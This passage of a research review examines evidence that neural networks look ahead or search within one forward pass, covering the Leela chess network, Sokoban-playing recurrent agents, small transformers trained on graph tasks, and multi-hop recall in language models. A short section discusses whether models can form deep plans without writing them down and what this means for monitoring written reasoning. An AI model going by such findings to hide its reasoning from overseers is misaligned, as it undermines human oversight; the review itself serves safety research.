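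Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often got the first move right without detecting why it worked. His own study had discarded puzzles that the tiny network could solve, to try to exclude such lucky guesses. The critic had considered a similar filter but rejected it because people could object that it selected problems that networks are bad at. Jenner also found it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, but disagreed that the test could rule out a larger role.

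Later figures from Sandmann and colleagues support Jenner on this point. On Lichess puzzles filtered in much the same way, Leela's average estimate was 63.0% when it chose the right move. It was 21.6% on a different set, where Leela chose the wrong move after ranking the right one first at an earlier layer. Some of the gap may come from differences between the puzzles, but it is about four times as large as the gap in the composed problems.

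Their analysis also shows why a moderate estimate does not prove that Leela missed the mate. The estimate for a board is close to the average of its estimates for the boards one move later, weighted by the probability of each move:

V ≈ Σ p(m) × V(m)

Suppose Leela gives the mating move a probability of 50% and estimates an 80% chance of winning after it, while all other moves lose. The average across moves, weighted by their probabilities, is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, even though Leela chooses the right move and gives it most of its true value. A thorough search that had found the mate would return a certain win, however much probability Leela gave the other moves. The test is therefore good evidence that Leela does not calculate mates reliably, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't look ahead at all.

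### Winning moves that disappear in the last layers

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether Leela might look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. They read out its preferred move after each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. In games between these readouts, playing strength rose only from 993 to 1117 rating points between layers 5 and 11, then jumped to 1356 at layer 12, 1670 at layer 13, and 2268 for the whole network. The jump begins at the layer where L12H12 brings back information about the third move, though many other things change in those layers too.

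In some puzzles, the correct move was Leela's first choice at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. After filtering for difficulty as Jenner and colleagues had done, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

One of these mates begins with a queen sacrifice on b1. After layer 13, Leela gave the sacrifice a probability of 57%. In the last layer this fell to 36.0%, just below the 36.1% for a quiet pawn move that leaves Leela's side losing.

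The researchers repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether look-ahead had failed there and an earlier layer had preferred the right move by chance. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and the probe found that square 79% of the time, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

They also cut the single weight in L12H12 and looked at the readout just before the last layer. They used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had indicated look-ahead and the correct move was still Leela's first choice at that point. Cutting the weight removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, while cutting all the head's other weights did so in only 9.8%. Cutting both the weight in L12H12 and the corresponding weight in another head raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%.

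So look-ahead contributes to many of the solutions that Leela later discards, but the results don't show that it produced all of them. In most puzzles, Leela still chose the correct move after the cut, either because the information took another route or because the move already ranked highly for simpler reasons. For example, the queen sacrifice captures a piece, and it was Leela's first choice after the first layer, well before any look-ahead could have finished.

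Most of the change happens very late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still in first place after the attention step of the last layer, so the final feed-forward step must have displaced it. Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, but Leela played a quiet move instead in 68.3% of the puzzles. The researchers measured how much the moves preferred at each layer would improve king safety and similar factors, and found that the late layers shift toward safe play. They argue that a learned preference for safety, sensible in most games, overrides the result of look-ahead.

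To test this, researchers steered Leela at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, a far larger gain than steering in random directions produced. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the errors. It's weaker evidence that steering only uncovers solutions Leela had already worked out, because with the same intervention Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Bold moves work far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so steering toward them should improve the score even where look-ahead hadn't found a solution.

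Leela fails on the forgotten puzzles even by the standard of its own training. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces the training targets, and on these puzzles it gave the correct move an average probability of 93.1%. Such targets would not have taught the last layer to play safe on these boards. The network probably fails because boards like these hardly ever occurred in training.

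These puzzles show that a wrong answer does not prove a network failed to look ahead. Finding look-ahead inside a network is also not enough to predict what the network will do, because other parts of it may outweigh the look-ahead.

### Whether Leela searches

The evidence so far concerns a single line of play. A network could represent one promising line, evaluate it as bad, and choose a safe move instead without comparing two lines. Jenner gives this as an example of look-ahead that arguably isn't search, but strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines.

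Cruz has the best published evidence on whether Leela considers alternative lines of play. From about 4 million puzzles, Cruz found 609 in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and each move led to a predictable reply and follow-up. Patching the activations on the target square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. The attention head L12H12 also appeared to carry information back along each line separately.

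Part of this effect is automatic, because the probabilities of all moves add up to 100%, so anything that lowers the probability of one first move raises the others. The result still indicates that Leela processes later moves from two lines in the same pass, and that both influence its choice. But the network may compare the two lines only in its final step, when it turns scores into probabilities. The groups were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each, and Leela clearly favored one of the two moves in at least half of the puzzles.

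Jenner described a more telling experiment to Filan, but it remains unpublished and covered only a few puzzles, each with two different first moves that led to checkmate. When the researchers interfered with one of the moves, Leela still evaluated the position as winning. When they interfered with both, the evaluation dropped by more than the sum of the two separate effects. This is what one would expect from a network that evaluates a position by its best available line, and the experiment is worth repeating on a large set of puzzles.

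The forgotten puzzles are evidence against a dependable search within a single pass. Sandmann and colleagues gave Leela the board after the correct move and the board after the move it had chosen, and in 97.0% of cases it gave the first board the higher probability of winning. A search one move deep using Leela's own evaluations would therefore nearly always have preferred the correct move to the one it played. Such a search needs a separate pass for each board, so one can't expect a single pass to do the same work. But whatever comparison takes place inside the pass is much less reliable than even a very short explicit search.

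Search is therefore plausible in Leela but not established. Even if later experiments confirm it, Leela might not be a mesa-optimizer. Jenner thinks any search in it would rely on many chess-specific rules of thumb and might never represent the goal of winning. Chess may favor look-ahead more than most tasks do, although researchers have also found signs of planning in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

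## Sokoban agents that plan without a built-in planner

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner leaves a box stuck there and usually makes the level unsolvable. The levels discussed here normally have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight by eight squares.

Leela learned to predict the results of a search program. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan without that help. They trained one by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each box on a target, a larger reward for finishing the level and a small penalty for every step. They gave it no search procedure and no model of how Sokoban works.

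### A network that loops before each move

Their network is called a DRC, for deep repeated ConvLSTM. Its hidden state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. A layer updates each square mainly from that square and its eight neighbors. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. If s is the hidden state left over from the previous move, x is the current board, and f is one run through the three layers, the new hidden state is

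s′ = f(f(f(s, x), x), x)

Each run through the layers is called a tick, and one forward pass applies nine layers in sequence. The network chooses its move from s′ and also starts the next move from s′, so the next pass can continue any unfinished computation.

DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent with a built-in procedure for simulating the future. On levels with seven boxes, DRC(3,3)'s performance dropped by only 3.5%. On a harder set of levels, forcing DRC agents to stand still for a few steps at the start raised their success rate by about 5%.

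Guez and colleagues define planning by behavior, and the signs they look for include good generalization and the ability to benefit from extra time. But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behavior, so later researchers examined the agents' hidden states.

### Reading and editing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe was given only the 32 numbers for its square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, and adding the numbers for neighboring squares hardly helped, so the network stores its plan for a square in the numbers for that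 square. The predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board.

The researchers then watched the arrows change from tick to tick. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, until they met. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor to a target. This would have blocked the agent's path to another box, and within a few ticks the network switched to a longer route. In another level, the network first planned to push two boxes to the same target. One of them could reach only that target, so the network redirected the other. Here the network handled interfering subgoals, which Kambhampati and colleagues consider essential to planning.

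These are selected examples from levels that the researchers built to make plans easy to see. The network also sometimes failed to revise its plan, keeping to the longer route after the researchers opened a shortcut by removing a wall partway through a level.

A test with corridors of different lengths is more systematic. The agent starts next to a box that it could push straight onto a target at the corridor entrance. This earns an immediate reward but seals off another box and target at the far end. The researchers gave the agent extra "thinking steps", which are forward passes during which it had to stand still. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no extra steps for corridors of length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14. Each extra step let the agent handle a corridor about four squares longer. It is not obvious why a network that merely recognized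 bad pushes by their appearance would need more time for a longer corridor.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses these plans by editing them through steering, which means adding a probe's direction for a given answer to the hidden state at a square. They used 400 levels with a short route and a long one. In half of them the agent had to walk the route, and in the other half it had to push a box along it. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the "never" direction along the short route and marked only the first square of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with edits that used random directions of similar size.

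| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The experiments on Leela did not include a test of this kind. Bush and colleagues marked only one square of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest. The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, though their results varied widely.

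In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on difficult standard levels. Their probe could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing a box's direction changed the agent's action to match in 49% of cases, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success. Edits to the agent's own direction succeeded in 7% and 21% of cases by the same two measures. Many of these edits would have required a move that ruined the level. Each edit also changed only one square, so the rest of the hidden state still contained the old plan. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan.

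### Agents that pace before acting

Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving the agent six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. In levels that the agent could solve only with this extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

Trained agents also give themselves extra time. They sometimes walk in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces their reward. The researchers recorded 13,702 such cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. The probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at similar times outside cycles, so agents tended to circle when their plans were poor. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. The faster rise alone is weak evidence that circling serves a purpose,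 because a poor plan has more room to improve.

Two interventions provide better evidence. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early cycles, as one would expect if the agent no longer needed them. The researchers also trained agents that were penalized less for standing still than for moving. These agents replaced many of their cycles with standing still, while the total time they spent on both stayed about the same. The network, which has only 1.3 million parameters, had therefore learned from reward alone to delay acting while its plan was unfinished.

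### How routes grow through the network

A follow-up by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explains much of the mechanism. Each layer of the network has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square on the board. The researchers found that 59 of the network's 96 channels represent future movements. For example, a high value for a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing the same number of movement channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41%.

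The weights between channels extend the routes. If "push right" is active on one square, the weights activate it on the next square to the right. Similar weights extend routes backward from targets. Weaker weights start turns, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it.

Walls produce negative values, and the same weights carry these back along the route and erase it. In one level, a route growing backward from a target went straight at a fork and hit a wall. The negative values spread back to the fork, and the other branch grew until it reached the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network kept the blocked branch and planned a route through the wall. In cases from 512 levels, the same edit kept the route from fading 85% of the time in the channels for distant moves and 49% of the time in the channels for imminent moves.

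Competing routes suppress each other. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon shut down the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

The explanation also helped the researchers fix a failure. The network could not solve zigzag levels wider than 15 squares, and on large boards its routes faded as they grew. The researchers took the weights that maintain and extend routes and multiplied them by 1.2, which allowed the network to solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide. Four other networks trained from different random starting points had the same kinds of channels and weights.

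### Whether this is search

For a single box, the network generates alternative routes and drops all but one. Two routes can be active at once, a route that hits a wall disappears, and competition between the remaining routes leaves one. It is harder to tell whether the network evaluates the routes.

In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search. They couldn't find a representation of how good each plan was, and the benefit of thinking time did not track how much work A\* needed on the same level. In the later paper, they argue that the strength of a route's activity works somewhat like an estimate of its value, because it grows from targets, becomes negative at walls and determines which route the agent chooses.

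That estimate is crude. The researchers set up a level with a route of 13 squares and another of 7, both already planned to within two squares of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left to plan and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. It apparently favors the route that connects to the target first or most strongly, rather than comparing lengths. The shortest route usually connects first anyway, because routes grow by about one square per layer.

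This is enough to count as search. Breadth-first search, a standard path-finding algorithm, also explores many routes step by step and accepts the first to reach the goal, without comparing the values of complete plans. The DRC evaluates routes mostly by checking whether they are blocked and how soon they connect. The network therefore generates, evaluates and drops alternatives for individual boxes. There is less evidence that it searches over complete solutions to a level, including the order in which to move the boxes. Bush and colleagues' examples show that it handles some conflicts between boxes, but the known mechanism does not explain when the agent switches from one box to another. Small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a level can also make its plan worse.

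Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer. It qualifies if activity spreading from the targets counts as an internal objective. A stricter reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition would require an objective that the network uses to score whole plans, but the movement channels do not record how long a plan is.

### What changes without the loop

These results do not carry over directly to language models, mainly because a DRC reuses its layers. It can learn one rule for extending a route by a square and apply it at every tick. Planning for the next move then continues from the result. With three thinking steps, the corridors of length 14 required four passes, or 36 applications of a layer, before the agent's first move. A standard transformer uses each layer once per pass, so it would have to learn a similar rule separately in many layers.

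A DRC doesn't need to loop several times per move to play well. In Guez and colleagues' experiments, a DRC with nine different layers and one tick per move learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but eventually solved more medium-difficulty levels (94% versus 91.5%). However, it still carried its hidden state from one move to the next.

A ResNet is a closer comparison because it passes the board through its layers once per move and keeps nothing between moves. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks of layers and found preliminary signs of planning. The boxes' routes became easier to read from its activations until about block 10, and the agent's own route until about block 16, so the network seems to plan the boxes' movements first. Editing the representations of these routes in the first block also changed the agent's route as intended. In two of the four levels they illustrate, the network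 had a complete plan for the boxes by block 10. This kind of planning therefore does not strictly require recurrence.

Recurrence seems to help Sokoban agents. In the 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, the recurrent DRC(3,3) network solved 77% of medium-difficulty levels, while a ResNet with more than twice as many parameters solved 59%. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban agents with about the same computing budget. The best recurrent agent used four layers and earned more reward than the best non-recurrent one, which used eight.

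Sokoban also suits these networks unusually well. Their hidden states have the shape of the board, and they can extend a route from one square to the next. A language model has no built-in map of the possible continuations of a text. Looped transformers, like DRCs, reuse layers within a pass, but an ordinary looped model can't feed its final hidden state into the first layer when it starts the next token.

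## Training experiments: what small networks learn when a task needs search

How an ordinary transformer could search within a pass is less obvious than how a Sokoban agent does. Researchers have studied this by training small transformers from scratch on randomly generated puzzles. They know every training example and can test the network on puzzles it has never seen, whereas with a model trained on internet text, it is hard to rule out that the training data contained the answer or something close to it. They also know which steps a solution requires, so they know what to look for in the hidden states.

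### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 6 layers and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes that branch out from a root, with at most two children per node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, followed by the goal, which is a node with no children, and then the root. The network must write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

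The network learned to trace the path upward from the goal. Each node has only one parent, so this avoids the choice of branch it would face at every fork going down from the root. Suppose the path from root to goal is 3 → 7 → 12 → 5. The first layer copies the name of each parent to the position of its child, and copies the goal to the last position of the prompt. At that last position, layer 2 looks up the parent of 5 and finds 12, layer 3 finds 7, and layer 4 finds 3. The network can then write 7, the next node on the path. With six layers, it can climb five steps.

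The researchers tested this account with causal scrubbing, a stricter form of activation patching. If layer 3 only supplies the node two steps above the goal, its output should be interchangeable with the output it gives on any other tree with the same node in that position. They made such swaps for the attention head in each layer, and the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

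For longer paths, the network uses commas and other positions whose information it doesn't need as extra storage. It climbs from other nodes in parallel at these positions, then joins the partial paths at the last position. Replacing the hidden states at the storage positions had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little at five, and a clear effect on longer ones. The last two layers also favor children of the current node that have children of their own, since a dead end seldom leads to the goal. The network therefore looks ahead as far as its layers allow and relies partly on this rule of thumb beyond that.

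This is strong evidence that a transformer can look ahead in one pass, because nodes further along the path determine which node it writes next. It is weaker evidence of search, because a network that climbs from the goal never has to choose between alternatives. The setup also made the task easier by giving each node one token for when it starts a connection and another for when it ends one. Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed only prompts that listed the connections from the bottom of the tree upward, although they saw signs of similar mechanisms when the connections were listed in other orders.

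### The star-graph task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a similar task that transformers fail. The graph is a star, with several arms leading away from a central node. The network is given a goal at the end of one arm and has to write out the path to it from the center. With five arms of five nodes each, counting the shared center, the graph has 5 × 4 + 1 = 21 nodes. The prompt lists its 20 connections in random order, and the node numbers change from one example to the next.

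Suppose the center is 8, the goal is 61 and the correct arm is 8 → 35 → 14 → 90 → 61. Five connections start at 8, so to choose 35 the network has to find out which arm ends at 61. After that it only needs to copy, because the only connection starting at 35 leads to 14. A network that picks an arm at random and follows it to the end will be right 20% of the time. After training on 200,000 examples, a small transformer was right 19.1% of the time. GPT-2 large, which was pretrained on ordinary text, reached 19.4%.

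Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the way language models are trained. Because the training text always supplies the correct earlier tokens, the model can learn to predict 14, 90 and 61 by copying from the list. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. Once the model has learned to copy, only predicting 35 can still train it to plan. Ordinary training does shape early hidden states to help predict later tokens, but here the model can already predict those tokens by copying.

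That one choice is hard to learn because getting from 61 back to 35 takes three lookups in a row, and the answer is no better than a guess unless all three are right. Training improves a network in small steps, but getting only one or two of the lookups right doesn't improve the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the network then has to try combinations of operations blindly. If there were ten candidate operations for each lookup, for instance, three lookups would give 1,000 combinations, and each further lookup would multiply that by ten.

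They checked this explanation by changing what GPT-2 large trained on.

| Training on the five-arm graph | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Standard | 19.4% |
| First step only | 18.9% |
| Path written from goal to center | 99.6% |
| Filler tokens in place of the correct earlier steps | 99.0% |

Writing the path backward is easy because each step is a single lookup. With filler tokens, the model has nothing to copy from and must work out the entire path from the prompt. It learned the steps nearest the goal first, as it would if it were working backward from there. This result shows that GPT-2 large can hold the whole plan in its hidden states before it writes anything, although the small transformer failed completely when trained this way. The model also failed when trained on the first step alone, so copying only removes the help that later steps could have given and does not make the first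 step itself harder to learn.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same problem would affect story writing, where an author may need to know how a conflict ends before introducing it. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the problem extends to ordinary text.

### Small changes that make the task learnable

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, trained small transformers on a constant supply of new star graphs. They still could not learn the original task, even with only nine nodes. But any one of several changes made it learnable on small graphs:

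- hiding some of the correct earlier steps during training
- training the model to rank all the remaining steps of the path above other nodes, with the nearest first
- training on certain branching trees and testing on stars
- using any node on the arm as the goal, instead of always the last one
- mixing arms of different lengths

Frydenlund argues that each change works by giving the network easier versions of the same problem. If the goal is sometimes only two steps from the center, a single lookup solves the task, and the network can learn that before it has to chain several lookups. The last two changes leave the copying shortcut fully available, so the shortcut cannot be the whole reason for the original failure.

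Frydenlund had models begin by listing the first and last node of every arm. The models learned to identify and sort these nodes, but they usually could not match a first node with the last node of the same arm, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Matching the nodes requires following connections, not choosing between arms. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm, not planning. This distinction matters less for look-ahead, because the network has to follow the connections to represent the later steps at all.

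Standard training still fails on stars of one fixed size with the goal always at the end of an arm, so the narrow version of Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim holds. Frydenlund's methods also stop working as the arms become longer or more numerous. The broader suggestion, that predicting the next token is a poor way to learn planning in general, looks much weaker. Ordinary text probably resembles Frydenlund's variants more than the original task, because a writer sometimes has to prepare for the next word and sometimes for the end of a paragraph.

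### Searching larger graphs

Trees and stars have only one route back from the goal. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) used graphs in which routes can split and rejoin, so searching backward also involves choices. The transformer had six layers and had to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal. Unlike an ordinary language model, it let every token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

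How well the network learned depended on its training examples. In simple random graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a network trained on these did poorly when it had to look further. The researchers then built a balanced set in which all distances were equally common and shortcuts didn't help. After training on 883 million of these examples, with up to 41 nodes each, the network was almost always right, including on other types of graph. A network trained on distances of up to 12 steps could also manage 13 and 14, but no more.

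Saparov and colleagues found that the network works on all nodes in parallel. At each node's position, it stores a set of nodes that can be reached from there, and each layer merges sets that overlap. If it has recorded that node 1 leads to node 5 and that node 5 leads to node 9, a single layer can record that node 1 leads to node 9. The distance covered can therefore double with every layer. Ten layers could cover about a thousand steps this way, compared with ten steps if each layer added only one. The trained network often merged smaller sets than it could have, which helps explain why it did not get past 14 steps.

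This is closer to search than climbing a tree is, because the network follows many routes at once and uses the results to choose between them. It also shows that the number of layers does not directly limit how many steps ahead a network can look, because a transformer can work on parts of a long chain in parallel if the problem allows it.

But training became unreliable on larger graphs. For each maximum graph size, the researchers trained 14 networks from different random starting points, and the share that learned the task fell toward zero as the graphs grew. Making the networks larger did not clearly reduce the amount of training they needed. Letting them write out their search made the task easier to learn, but they still struggled on larger graphs. These networks were all tiny by current standards, and the researchers say much larger models might behave differently.

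### Chains of memorized facts

In the graph tasks, the prompt contains all the facts the network needs, but a language model often has to combine facts it learned during training. To answer "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", it has to recall that Jennifer's instructor is, say, Robert, and then recall Robert's teacher. Each step of recall is called a hop. Robert, who links the two hops but isn't named in the question, is called the bridge entity.

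In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on invented facts about 500 people, connected by 20 relations such as "teacher". The training data included every fact but only some of the questions that combine them. The researchers then tested the network on the remaining questions, which it had to answer immediately. They increased the number of training questions in large steps until accuracy exceeded 80%.

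| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The number of training questions needed grew about tenfold with each hop. With half as many people and relations, it grew fivefold from two hops to three and fourfold from three to four. Yao and colleagues call this growth exponential, although three points are weak evidence for that, and they did not look for the smallest number that would suffice for two hops. But the cause they identify would produce exponential growth. When they allowed only one possible relation for each of the first two hops, the network learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. So the network needs more examples mainly because there are more ways to combine relations, a number that is multiplied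 by 20 with each hop. The network also generalized to a larger share of unseen questions as the chains grew longer (last column).

Probes and activation patching showed that the trained network looks up one bridge entity after another. Changing the first had its largest effect in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later ones mattered in deeper layers. The researchers also proved that the number of layers L must, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the number of hops k:

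L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits used to store each number, d is the length of a hidden state and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the starting person does not affect where the network attends. For the network in this experiment, with hidden states of 768 numbers, 12 heads and 32-bit numbers, the denominator is about 2.4 million, so the formula would allow more than two million hops per layer. It shows that depth must eventually grow with the number of hops, but it is too loose to help estimate how many hops a real model can manage. The order of the lookups is better evidence that each hop uses some of the available layers.

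The order of training matters too. When the network learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop ones, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Mixing the easier questions in from the start helped much less.

Networks do not always need a chain of lookups to use facts they have memorized. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues returned to the star graph, but had a transformer memorize one huge star during training instead of reading a new one in each prompt. The network could name the first node of an arm it had never had to trace when given the node at the arm's end. Accuracy reached 100% in some cases, and the network succeeded on stars with as many as 50,000 nodes. It succeeded even when its only training on paths was to predict the first node. GPT-2 large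 had failed under that condition when the graphs were in the prompt.

The network had given all the nodes on an arm similar vectors. It could therefore pick the center's neighbor most similar to the goal, without going through the nodes in between. This took a single comparison, although the question seems to need up to ten lookups. This complicates tests of large language models, because a correct answer to a question with several hops doesn't prove that the model went through each hop.

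### How deep a plan training can discover

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tried to separate what a network can do from what it learns to do in training. They used star graphs, scored only the first step of the path, and trained each model on arms of a single length, so it could not learn easier versions of the task first. The table gives the longest arm, counted in steps from the center to the goal, on which each model learned to beat chance.

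| Model | Training examples | Longest arm learned |
|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer trained from scratch | 100,000 | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 steps |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 steps |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 steps |

The small transformer's success at three steps is consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's results, since their five-node arms are four steps long. Giving it 16 or 32 layers did not help it learn four steps. Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, with its written reasoning turned off. They couldn't train it, but with a few solved examples in the prompt, it beat chance up to seven steps. On stars with four six-step arms, its score corresponds to choosing the right arm about 81% of the time.

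Xu and colleagues stress that GPT-4o managed only two more steps than a tiny transformer, but the small gain is less striking given that GPT-4o had a thousandth as many training examples. The results at the limit are also uneven. On five-step arms, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect with four or five arms but no better than chance with two or three, which should be easier. A fixed limit on depth would not produce this pattern. Some training runs seem to find the strategy by chance while others don't. If so, more runs or more data might raise the limit.

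The best evidence that training is the bottleneck comes from testing models on longer arms than they trained on. Models trained on five steps beat chance on arms of up to eight steps, but no model trained directly on six, seven or eight steps beat chance. So the network could carry out the longer plan at least some of the time, but training on the longer problem did not teach it to do so.

There are also signs of a limit on carrying out plans. When the models failed on longer arms, they often answered with a node further along the correct arm. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. A model that works back from the goal and runs out of steps before reaching the center would make this kind of error. When Xu and colleagues taught the models to write out each step back from the goal, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

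### Whether the limit is capacity or training

In most of the failures on short paths, the network could represent a solution but training did not find it. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) showed that an ordinary language model can represent a solution to the star task with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the arm's length. Changing the training data helped in two cases. GPT-2 large learned such a solution once it could no longer copy, and Saparov and colleagues' networks learned to look much further ahead when their training included short problems as well as long ones.

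It is harder to tell whether the failures on large graphs come from limited capacity or from training. Saparov and colleagues' merging method should work on larger graphs in principle, but a network of fixed width may not be able to store all the sets it would need. Larger networks didn't learn reliably either, which points toward training, but the researchers tested them only at small sizes. Brinkmann and colleagues' network clearly reached a capacity limit, since it guessed when paths were too long for its layers.

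Some researchers try to train look-ahead directly. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) let a transformer feed its hidden states back into its input for several steps before it writes a token, and train those states to predict the next tokens. On standard Sudoku puzzles, this raised accuracy from 12.5% to 35.5%. Adding the same number of filler tokens didn't raise it. But each extra step is another pass through the network, so some of the gain may come from the added depth rather than better training.

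Xu and colleagues argue that their results support monitoring written reasoning, because a model that cannot discover deep hidden plans will have to write them down. This is reasonable for models that learn only from final answers. But a limit that comes from training is less dependable than one set by the number of layers, because developers could remove it without changing the architecture. Xu and colleagues also taught the small transformer to write out its steps, then gradually removed those steps from the training examples. It learned to solve six-step problems with two arms in a single pass, twice the depth it had discovered by itself, although the method did not fully carry over to more complex graphs.

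## Behavioral tests: two-hop and three-hop questions answered at once

Outside researchers can't retrain the largest commercial models from scratch and can rarely examine their hidden states, but they can ask a model a question that takes several steps and require the answer as its first word. If the model is right and could not have guessed or memorized the answer, it must have done the steps without writing them down.

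Many of these tests chain facts together. "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" takes two hops, from the song to John Lennon, who is the bridge entity, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Chained recall is a weaker ability than planning because the question fixes every step and leaves the model no options to compare, so a model could answer every two-hop question and still plan badly. But a plan also consists of steps that depend on earlier ones, so a model that can't join two familiar facts without writing out its reasoning is unlikely to work out a long plan that way. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) similarly argues that joining two facts is so basic that a fundamental inability to do it without written reasoning would suggest that many complex tasks also require written reasoning.

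### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced two hops inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same kind of attribution graphs they used for rhymes. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas, so Haiku must have supplied the bridge entity.

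When the researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so the second hop uses whichever state the first hop identifies.

The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that doesn't pass through Texas. This is unsurprising, since the two cities often appear in the same texts. Both paths favor the same answer, so a correct answer to an ordinary two-hop question may come from two hops, an association, or both. Researchers can't run the California test on most commercial models, so they have to choose questions for which a shortcut is unlikely.

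### When the model finds the bridge entity too late

Many models can answer a question about each fact separately but still fail the combined question. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Hopping Too Late* that the order of the layers is part of the reason. Suppose a model with 32 layers can look up Lennon's spouse only in layers 8 to 15. It can find Yoko Ono if it has identified Lennon by layer 7, but not if it identifies him at layer 20, because layers 8 to 15 have already run and the pass can't go back to them.

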